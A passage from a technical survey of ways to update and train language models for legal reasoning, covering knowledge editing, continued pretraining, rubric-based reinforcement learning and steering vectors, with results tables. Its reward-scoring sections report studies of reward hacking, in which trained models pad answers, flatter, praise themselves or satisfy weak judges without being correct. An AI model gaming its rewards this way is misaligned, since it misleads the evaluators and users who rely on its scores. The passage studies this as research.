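| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10 and 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Storing the fact in six layers instead of one raised the average by 15.5 points. The whole gain came from questions that need the edited fact second, and scores on the other questions fell slightly. But the model also preferred the true answer less often for similar subjects that the edit should not have touched, falling from 76.3% to 17.0% (last column). Its fluency score fell by more than half.

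Some of the gain may not come from reasoning. When the edited fact is the second step of a question, the edited object is also the final answer. After an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, "Spain" is the correct answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" A model that merely gave "Spain" too often would get this right without working out which building is the tallest. He and colleagues found that their edited models gave the new answer where it didn't belong. A model with the same fault might answer "two years" for every kind of legal claim, which would be right for new injury claims but wrong for many others.

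### Practising with the new fact

Yao and colleagues used their explanation to design a better way to update a model. Their training text gives the new fact in several wordings and adds small puzzles that require it. In one example, the new fact is that a person's citizenship has changed from Swiss to Japanese. In one puzzle, three people wear red, blue and green, this person wears green, and the model must name the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to work out who that is before it can recall the fact, so the fact must be available in later layers. In another puzzle, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page shows this person's country. It has to recall the citizenship and then use it to find the page.

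They trained a LoRA on this text across all the layers of the model. The tests came from MQuAKE, a standard collection of questions with two to four steps. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Single steps, invented changes (%) | Full questions, invented changes (%) | Full questions, real changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME for many edits at once | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
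| LoRA trained on the new facts alone | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 |

After an edit with ROME, the model got 86.8% of the separate steps right but only 17.6% of the questions that combine them. CaKE more than tripled the score on those questions and kept Llama's scores on four general tests within about a point of the original. The puzzles mattered less in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where CaKE beat LoRA by 12 points on the invented changes instead of 30. Larger models may need less practice to connect a new fact with what they already know.

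CaKE is called an editing method, but it trains the model on exercises, so its results support further training more than small, targeted changes to the weights. Exercises to teach the changed limitation period would need to include claims from before and after 1 January 2025, so that the model learned to check the date before choosing a period. Yao and colleagues tested CaKE only on general facts.

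All of these experiments made the model answer immediately. A reasoning model can first write "this is a personal injury claim", which puts the subject's name into the text and gives an early edit another chance to take effect. Yao and colleagues expect written reasoning to help for this reason, but note that its intermediate steps can still be inconsistent. Hopping too late is therefore probably a smaller problem in current reasoning models than in these tests. However, written reasoning would not recover the three-year period if an edit had really erased it.

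### Damage from many edits

Legislatures change many rules, so any method that keeps a model current by editing has to keep working after a very large number of edits. The Thai legal collection that Akarajaradwong and colleagues use holds 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections, or nearly four versions of each section on average.

In *LeKUBE*, Wang and colleagues used ROME to edit 180 articles of law into a single copy of each model. Baichuan2 then decided none of the test cases correctly. When they instead edited a fresh copy for each of the nine chapters in the test, an average of 20 articles per copy, Baichuan2 decided 35.6% correctly, which was still worse than with no update. The accuracy of LegalAID, a legal model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 30.0% with separate copies to zero with a single copy.

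MEMIT is designed for bulk editing, but it also got worse as edits accumulated. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MEMIT's accuracy on multi-step questions in GPT-J fell from 12.3% with one edited example to 1.8% with 3,000. In Yao and colleagues' tests, MEMIT barely changed Llama 3 8B's scores on general benchmarks, yet the model answered only 11.5% of the multi-step questions correctly. Newer editors that avoid breaking a model may therefore still leave it unable to use what they added.

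ROME also took more time and more processors than full fine-tuning. It needed 3,400 seconds on four graphics processors to update Baichuan2 with the 180 articles, while full fine-tuning needed 1,809 seconds on two.

One alternative is to keep the old law alongside the new. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system that freezes the language model and trains a growing set of small adapters on legal text from different periods. For each question, it chooses the adapter that best fits the period and subject. This suits the pedestrian's case better than overwriting a fact, but the system can't learn a new statute until text about it appears in the training data.

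### Editing as belief revision

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing is difficult partly because of the task itself. Updating a model resembles belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on which old beliefs to give up. The paper lists twelve open problems, several of which are familiar in law.

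One problem is that an edit normally arrives as a bare sentence without a source. A lawyer who heard only that "the period is two years" would ask which statute sets that period, and from what date. Another problem is that a change can leave several possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it would not be clear where they did live. When a legislature repeals a statute, an older rule might come back into force or a different statute might apply, and the repeal alone may not settle which.

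It is also unclear what an edit changes. A language model learns from many authors who disagree, so it may represent what various kinds of writer would say instead of one consistent view. Hase and colleagues suggest that this could be why edits fail to carry over from one context to another. An edited model might then give the new period in answer to a quiz question and the old one in a letter to a client.

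To compare edits with an exact standard, they invented a small world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose 5% of one school's graduates are politicians and 60% of another's. If new evidence makes it 95% likely that someone attended the second school rather than the first, the chance that they are a politician should rise from 5% to about 57%.

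Hase and colleagues trained a model on text about this world and then edited it with a rank-one LoRA. The edited model gave the edited fact correctly every time. But where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer in only 1% of cases.

The 1% figure is weak evidence of how current models behave, because this model had only 83 million parameters and handled "and", "or" and "not" incoherently even before the edits. The paper's more general argument is stronger. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting a fixed body of text and never requires it to revise what it has learned, so there is little reason to expect that a few more steps of the same training on one sentence would lead the model to sensibly revise everything connected with that sentence.

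A developer could instead train the model on many generated documents that treat the change as settled, such as commentaries, judgments and letters to clients. CaKE's puzzles are a modest version of this idea. The documents could include the starting date and the treatment of older claims, which a triple can't express. A good test would be to quote an old textbook to the model and check whether it still gives two years for a new claim and three for the pedestrian's. Most of the model's earlier training data would support the old period, so a shallow update might fail this test.

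### Giving the model the right version

Prior and colleagues tested the main alternative, which is to leave the weights alone and supply the text. Their system finds the date in the question and discards every version of the law that was not in force then. The model picks the relevant statute, chooses paragraphs from its table of contents and reads them before answering. The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome on questions about a single provision:

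| Model and type of question | From memory (%) | With web search (%) | With date-filtered texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after training | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.2, older version applies | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version applies | 35.4 | 63.7 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older version applies | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 |

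The scores from memory are probably too low. The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but this condition provided no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of its 113 questions. Even so, every model except DeepSeek scored much higher with the filtered texts.

Web search was less reliable, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory. With web search, models scored clearly higher on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones, which is consistent with search engines favouring current law. A search for the pedestrian's limitation period would probably return pages about the new two-year rule.

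The right text didn't guarantee good reasoning. With the filtered texts, Claude Opus 4.5 earned full marks for its legal reasoning on only 48.7% of these questions. Worked examples might help. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao and colleagues) added five examples to the prompt, each showing how to reason from a new fact to its consequences. On MQuAKE's invented changes, Vicuna-7B's accuracy rose from 20.6% with the new fact alone to 87.3%, while ROME reached 12.2%. But the examples came from the same collection as the test questions and showed exactly the kind of reasoning the model needed, whereas a lawyer's questions would be less uniform.

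Prior and colleagues did not test any editor on their German questions. *LeKUBE* and RippleEdits do compare editing with prompting, and in both, the models did best when the new information was in the prompt.

A date filter could still get the pedestrian's case wrong. The question contains two dates, the accident in March 2024 and the lawsuit in June 2026, and a program that picked the second would retrieve the two-year rule. The accident date matters because the new law applies only to claims that arise from 2025 onwards. That provision may appear in the amending act but not in the section that sets the period, so the model would need both texts and would have to use the accident date to choose the period.

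## What would training have to supply?

Further training has already substantially improved small models' legal analysis. One team's 8-billion-parameter model answers 62% of a set of Chinese bar-exam questions correctly, compared with 45% for the general model of the same size. The team used established methods, training the model on legal text, worked examples and its own scored attempts. Scoring a legal argument is the harder problem, because a model can often learn to raise its score without improving its analysis. The training results come from law, mostly Chinese law. Some of the evidence on gamed scores comes from medicine and science, and the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, which is disputed, comes almost entirely from mathematics.

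### Knowledge of a legal system

In continued pretraining, developers continue training a base model to predict the next word, using statutes, judgments and textbooks. This can supply knowledge of a particular legal system, which steering vectors can't do and edits have done badly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, measured its effect separately from later training. They trained three base versions of Qwen3 on about 100 billion tokens, 60% legal and 40% general. They then trained the models to imitate 500,000 worked examples and finished with reinforcement learning. JEC-QA consists of questions from China's bar exam:

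| Version | JEC-QA, 1.7B (%) | JEC-QA, 4B (%) | JEC-QA, 8B (%) | LexEval, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 as released | 28.1 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 60.1 |
| Worked examples only | 26.3 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 63.7 |
| Legal text, then worked examples | 39.8 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 68.3 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 41.2 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 71.2 |

Training on legal text helped the smallest model most, adding 13.5 points on JEC-QA, compared with 3.8 for the largest. Without that text, training on the worked examples left the smallest model slightly below the released Qwen3, perhaps because it had too little legal knowledge to learn from them. However, the last part of the text stage also included the worked examples, so some of the gain may come from extra training on them.

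Specialising a model can make it forget other things. To limit this, Li and colleagues sorted the training text into groups by how well the base model already predicted it. They multiplied the sampling weight of the most familiar group by exp(5(1 − α)), where α is the current learning rate (the size of each training step) as a share of its maximum. At the start, α is close to zero and the multiplier is about 148, so familiar text makes up roughly 97% of the sampled text. That share falls to 20% as the learning rate reaches its maximum. The method worked better for the larger models. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the smallest model scored 62.6% after training on worked examples alone but 49.0% when it was trained on legal text first.

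Developers haven't settled on a training mix. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model whose continued pretraining used only 20% legal text. For US law, Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, trained ModernBERT on all US court opinions. ModernBERT had already been trained on about 500 times as much text as the original BERT, but the opinions still improved it significantly on every dataset connected to US courts. This is only weak evidence about legal argument, because ModernBERT classifies and searches text instead of writing it. But it suggests that specialist text can still help a model already trained on a lot of general text.

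Continued pretraining doesn't solve the problem of changed law. Li and colleagues kept only legal documents from the past five years and favoured statutes still in force. That filter suits a new claim, but it would tend to remove the superseded three-year limitation period that the pedestrian's claim depends on.

A model can look up such rules, but searching is also a skill. *AgentTune* (2026) reports that, on contract questions requiring several clauses, a single search found enough to answer 68.3%, while perfect retrieval would have found enough for 93.3%. Developers can train this skill separately. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes an agent trained only to find evidence, using imitation and reinforcement learning. A different model then uses that evidence to answer. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trains a search agent on dated legal material so that it accounts for which law applied at what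 time.

A model also has to notice that it needs to search. In *LRAS* (2026), the model searched in 202 of the 705 samples analyzed, and the search corrected an error in 58 of those.

### Building a long argument

Published judgments are one source of training examples, but judges write for other lawyers and leave out steps that a model would need. Distillation from a general model fills in those steps but can pass on that model's legal mistakes.

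Li and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. For a task such as predicting a judgment, a strong model worked through five stages: finding the facts, identifying the issues, retrieving the rules, applying them and reaching a conclusion. At each stage, it could consult statutes, precedents and instructions written by legal professionals. A model then merged the stages into one argument, and another model discarded any example that scored below 7 out of 10 on any quality measure.

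One step in this process could teach a small model to confidently state rules it hasn't learned. Because users rarely supply statutes with their questions, the researchers had a model rewrite each argument as though the law came from memory, which they expected to reduce hallucinations. LegalOne 8B's exam scores didn't carry over to the client consultations in *DLawBench*, where it came last.

Small models may also be unable to copy the long, self-correcting reasoning of stronger ones. *LegalDrill* (2026) therefore generates examples that target the small model's weaknesses. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) argues that distillation and retrieval are both necessary, because a model that reasons well from the wrong passage will confidently give a wrong answer.

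In reinforcement learning, the model practises on legal problems. As in the mathematics experiments, it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Autodata*, where they had a model write questions and marking criteria from court opinions. On many questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored zero in at least four of its five attempts.

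They therefore let the small model try each question and had another model revise the question until the attempts varied enough in quality to be useful. The revisions raised the small model's average score on the questions from 0.16 to 0.28. Training it on 2,800 revised questions then raised its score on the legal part of PRBench, a benchmark of professional questions, from 0.280 to 0.441. Training it on the same number of unrevised questions gave 0.377, and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored 0.404 without this training.

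A different model graded the final test, so the trained model hadn't just learned to write answers that the training judge scored highly. But PRBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so learning to cover more points in any answer would raise the score too.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained separate reward models to score legal style, content and reasoning. *LegalEvolver* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on predicting court judgments. The table shows the main gains:

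| Work | Starting model | Practice material | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 8B base | Statutes, cases and legal drafting, after the earlier stages | Matching text, correct options and model judges | JEC-QA: 44.6% for released Qwen3, 62.4% after all stages |
| Kulikov and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | 2,800 questions from court opinions | Model-written criteria, applied by a model | PRBench legal: 0.280 to 0.441 |
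| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Chinese exam questions and civil judgments | A learned score for legal content | Average of five tasks: 57.8 to 66.7 |
| *LegalEvolver* | Qwen3 8B, after imitation | 1,448 difficult cases | Correct statute, charge and sentence, plus criteria for good searches | Average: 58.5 to 61.5 |

### Exceptions and competing precedents

A program can create and check exercises about exceptions if it represents rules formally. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems in which facts support conclusions, other facts defeat them, and stated preferences settle some of the conflicts. In one type of problem, the model must propose a change to the rules or facts that makes a defeated claim succeed. A program then applies the change and checks whether the claim succeeds.

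The program accepts any change that has the right effect, without comparing it with a stored answer. In the trade-secret dispute, the supplier could defeat the claim by showing that it had reverse-engineered the product or that the process was not secret, and the program could accept either argument.

Training raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%, with gains on types and levels of problem it had not trained on. The gains extended to only some of the 13 outside benchmarks. The training problems are in formal logic, and the program starts with the relevant facts already identified. A court, by contrast, must first decide questions such as whether a password known to everyone in the building counts as a security measure.

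Evidence on training is thinnest for weighing precedents, and none of the legal models above was tested on it separately. In a fairly close exercise from Deveci and colleagues, the model has to add preferences that produce a requested set of outcomes, much as Bench-Capon inferred from *Mason* that access controls outweigh ease of reverse engineering. A similar exercise could give a model several decided cases, ask which ranking of factors they support, and then change one case. But this would not help much when two precedents genuinely conflict, since a lawyer then has to argue about which facts make a case similar.

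### Why a legal answer is hard to score

A correct legal verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct number in mathematics, and sound analyses can reach different verdicts. In the trade-secret dispute, the manufacturer should probably win, but a careful analysis might favour the supplier because the access controls were weak. That analysis would score zero if the answer key listed only "manufacturer".

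According to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, German examination law bars examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. They also may not penalise the same mistake twice when it leads to later ones. The survey found no study that had tested whether automatic graders follow either rule.

Human graders disagree too. In one German study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 exam answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.5 points on average, on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study of 17 US law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The usual formula for averaging n equally reliable graders gives the same result:

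reliability of the average = 0.58n / (1 + 0.58(n − 1))

Three graders would reach about 0.81. But Kulikov and colleagues' training produced 22,400 answers in a single pass, eight for each of 2,800 questions. Lawyers can't mark that many, so developers use a simpler signal or have a model judge the answers.

Cai and colleagues took a model already trained to imitate legal answers and trained it further, rewarding it only for correct final outcomes. Its score for the judgment rose from 36.1 to 37.6, but its score for identifying the dispute fell from 39.0 to 36.5 and its score for statutes fell from 39.4 to 37.9. The overall quality of its reasoning also fell slightly.

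The learned reward for reasoning avoided most of this damage, but raised the overall score by only 0.4 points. The original Qwen3 model still scored higher on statutes (42.1) than the model trained with either reward. The learned reward for legal content helped much more, which may mean listing the right elements is easier to teach than connecting them.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric divides a good answer into separate criteria, such as "explains why *Sandlin* is different". Nagl found that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring a model's marks closer to human ones.

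Rubrics written by lawyers are expensive. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that three experts worked on each question in turn, and each earned between $44 and $74 per question. At those rates, rubrics for 2,800 questions would cost roughly $370,000 to $620,000. A large AI company could afford that, but most university researchers could not.

Good lawyers may also recognise quality that they didn't put in the rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 law-firm tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either scored the answers against rubrics or said which of two they preferred. The preferences matched the intended order better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. But in individual comparisons, lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better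 only 67% of the time. The differences in quality also came from changes to the prompt, so rubrics might do better on differences that arise naturally.

Developers can train a reward model on such preferences. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models agree with legal preferences. It uses rubrics to find pairs of answers that clearly differ in quality, and people then check the pairs.

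Any of these scores can become unreliable once a model trains against it. In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because it usually stopped giving an answer. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so the model often reached the limit before it could answer. A longer limit might have prevented much of the collapse, but the reward still wouldn't have measured legal quality.

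Rubrics fail in less obvious ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions. They measured how often three stronger models all disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

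In over a third of these cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A legal rubric might require a model to explain that the plaintiff in *Sandlin* told both outsiders and the defendant about its information. A weak judge could give full marks to an answer that mentioned only the outsiders.

Even a strong judge scoring against a rubric can't check what the rubric leaves out. When judges in the same study compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those the model gave before training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A legal equivalent would be a memo that lists every possible defence and makes the one that matters hard to find.

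*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that models learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed template. This method would not add considerations that the rubric's writer forgot.

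### Checking parts of the analysis

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding parts of an analysis that a program can check. Citations are the simplest example. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) uses a three-part reward. The model gets up to one point for following the required format. If it passes that check, it gets up to half a point for citing only laws that appear in the prompt, and then up to one more point for how well its citations match the correct ones.

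The reward discourages invented citations, but a model can cite the right section and misstate its contents. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from their trained model's answers passed a format check, but passing doesn't show that the case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes further errors that a search for the case name would miss, such as a wrong page number or a real case name attached to another case's reference.

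*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) creates training pairs of correct and corrupted citations from a database of Ukrainian court decisions and the statutes they cite. It warns that telling correct citations from corrupted ones is easier than the reported accuracy suggests.

Tax calculations have exact answers too. The SARA dataset contains nine sections of the US tax code and questions about how much someone owes. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) points out that, unlike mathematics tests, these questions require the model to apply rules it reads in the prompt, not only arithmetic it has already learned. A model trained on these questions might memorise the answers, so *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) changes the rules and the amounts to create new questions.

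SARA is easy to check partly because its creators edited the statutes to remove ambiguity. The manufacturer and the supplier are arguing about the kind of ambiguous term that such editing would remove.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training models to translate law into formal code, with rewards based on tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. A model could still write code that passes every test but misapplies the law in situations the tests don't cover.

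Another approach scores each step of the reasoning. *LegalReasoner* (2025) scores a step separately for correctness, progress towards the judgment and potential, then keeps the lowest score, so good progress can't offset a legal mistake. A step with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.2 rather than the average, 0.67.

The result still depends on the source of the scores. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter model to judge legal validity, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that weak judges are the easiest to exploit. *LegalΔ* (2025) rewards reasoning for the information it adds, as measured from the model's own predictions, so it could also reward confident mistakes.

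In mathematics, researchers often estimate the value of a step by letting a model finish the solution several times and counting how many attempts reach the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this method. In law, the same method could reward a bad argument for leading to the right winner. Suppose the defendant won because it actually reverse-engineered a product. The step "the process wasn't secret because someone could have reverse-engineered it" would score well because it also leads to a win for the defendant, although *Mason* rejects that reasoning.

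### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Even a perfect score would leave open what training against it teaches. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, studied this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

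pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average success rate is 16% with one attempt per problem and more than 99% with 256. Reinforcement learning might raise the rate on A to 90% and reduce the rate on B to zero. The trained model would then average 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 256, because it would solve A more reliably but never solve B.

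Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, sizes and training algorithms, and concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths that the trained models used. If the same is true of legal reasoning, reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to check the other side's argument, but the knowledge and basic skill have to come from earlier training. A steering vector might then do much of what reinforcement learning does. This fits the finding that, in mathematics, steering recovered 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from distillation.

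Later work disputes the conclusion more than the measurements. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. Other problems became unsolvable at the same time, so the total did not show the gain. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

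*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method adds teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. The new ability may therefore come from the teacher, in which case the gains would be partly due to distillation.

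Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 256. Some abilities that seem new could therefore have existed before training but appeared very rarely. The difference would hardly matter to a lawyer who needs a good answer on the first attempt.

Evidence in papers from November 2026 is still mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but that the base model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts. The test had only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

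*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. During training, models mostly reuse the features they started with, so they improve fastest on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend their abilities, but they then forget how to solve some of the easy ones. Whether they can solve more or fewer problems overall depends on which effect is larger. This is probably the best current explanation because it accounts for both the new solutions and the lost ones.

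The legal results so far look more like sharpening. Kulikov and colleagues got their gains partly by making the questions easier, so that the model sometimes succeeded before training. Reinforcement learning on legal tasks alone also raised the MATH-500 score of Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model from 65.6% to 73.2%. This training can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it probably improved general reasoning habits.

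Nobody has settled whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's legal ability, and pass@k is hard to use in law because someone would have to read the arguments as well as the verdicts. If it can, developers would need to train on problems the model nearly always fails and recognise the rare good answer. A weak judge is likely to make mistakes on those problems.

### Are new training methods necessary?

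The main argument for new training methods is that existing rewards work best when the law is unambiguous or the criteria are complete, while legal experts are most useful when neither is true. Models also still have difficulty with exceptions. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), leading general models found only 55% to 64% of the exceptions in provisions that contained any. They were good at quoting the relevant text but often connected an exception to the wrong rule.

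In the same experiment, however, the general models did far better than ChatLaw and LawGPT, two specialised legal models, which supports the opposite view. This shows that a better general model can outperform a specialised one, but not that legal training is useless, because the two legal models are older and weaker. Scores on whole law-firm assignments have also risen quickly in 2026, but AI companies publish too little about their training to show whether new methods caused the rise.

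Training on legal data can help a small model nearly match a much larger one. LegalOne 8B scored 62.4% on JEC-QA, close to the 65.3% of Kimi K2, a general model with a trillion parameters. Li et al. and Kulikov et al. got most of their gains from better text, examples and questions, using familiar training algorithms. It would be sensible to try the same approach on a larger model, with retrieval for current law, before inventing another algorithm.

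That approach seems most likely to work for missing knowledge and routine multi-step analysis. It seems less likely to work for weighing precedents, because more data helps only if someone can tell which of two arguments is better. Lawyers' pairwise judgements are promising for this, but Yang and colleagues tested them only for evaluating answers, not for training a model.

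## How is the sufficiency of an intervention tested?

An intervention is sufficient for legal analysis if it can, by itself, make a model reason as well as a competent lawyer. Nobody appears to have published a test that could settle this for steering or editing. Researchers have instead tested conditions that a sufficient intervention would have to meet, such as beating a good prompt, working in more than one model and leaving other abilities intact. The best steering methods can now beat prompts at producing a chosen behaviour, but they damage the rest of the answer more than prompts do. That evidence comes from general text and mostly from small models, while the evidence on how to grade the answers comes from law.

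### Does it beat a good prompt?

A prompt costs almost nothing and needs no access to a model's internals, so a vector that does no better than a prompt has little practical use. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison for 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

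score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any mark is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the question scores zero.

Prompts written by another language model scored 0.894 on average, and fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741. The best trained steering method scored 0.543, and vectors computed by subtraction scored only 0.239. Yet the subtraction vectors were among the best at detecting the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.942. Because a direction can detect a concept well but produce it poorly, the trade-secret factors that Zhang and Ashley read from activations should be treated with caution.

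Steering has improved since then. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, recorded how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector makes the same change everywhere. They therefore trained a version whose strength depends on the activation:

h becomes h + α max(0, w · h + b) v

Here w and b are trained numbers that determine how strongly to apply v at each token. With this change at every layer, the smaller Gemma model scored 0.871 on AxBench, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and the larger one scored 1.120, compared with 1.075. But the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

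Prompting's advantage was less consistent when the model had to follow exact formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them with a prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method, but steering did better in two of the other three models. Some of these instructions contained a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector for "write in sections" can't encode. When these instructions were excluded, steering beat prompting in three of the four models. Legal instructions contain many such details. Combining prompting and steering worked best, reaching 93.1% for Gemma 2 9B, so a legal experiment should test whether steering improves on a good prompt as well as whether it can replace one.

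The broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, covers 23 methods and 15 measures. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B. All changes are relative to the unmodified model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
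| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vector computed by subtraction | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

In both models tested, no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored prompts without causing more side effects overall. This comparison weights eleven kinds of side effect equally. Someone who cared only about expressing the concept might still choose steering, but a lawyer would also care a great deal about relevance.

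The second row shows that using the fixed template as the only baseline would have made steering look much better than it is.

Steering now performs almost as well as fine-tuning on this kind of task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.867 for a trained shift adapter and 0.914 for LoRA on the same 500 concepts, under its own version of the test. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's poor results for sparse autoencoders and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. But a model can mention a bridge without building a chain of argument, so none of these scores measures reasoning.

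### Does it work in other models and on other inputs?

Most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours the tokens whose probability has risen most. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the original 7-billion-parameter Llama's score from 26% to 32%. With the best settings for each of the nine other models, only one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. The researchers found that right and wrong answers tended to become likely at the same layer, so comparing layers can't separate them. They also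 found a scoring error in the original study. Correcting it cut Llama's gain on another TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

The other two methods compress the examples in a prompt into a vector. Da Silva and colleagues tried them on eleven word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, and searched every layer for the best place to add the vector. The results still varied widely between models, and many models did not improve.

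Even within one model, some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested them on two-option questions. For some behaviours, the vector pushed many of the answers the wrong way. Braun looked for the cause in the contrasting examples. If dᵢ is the difference between the activations for one pair of examples, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences, then:

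directional agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

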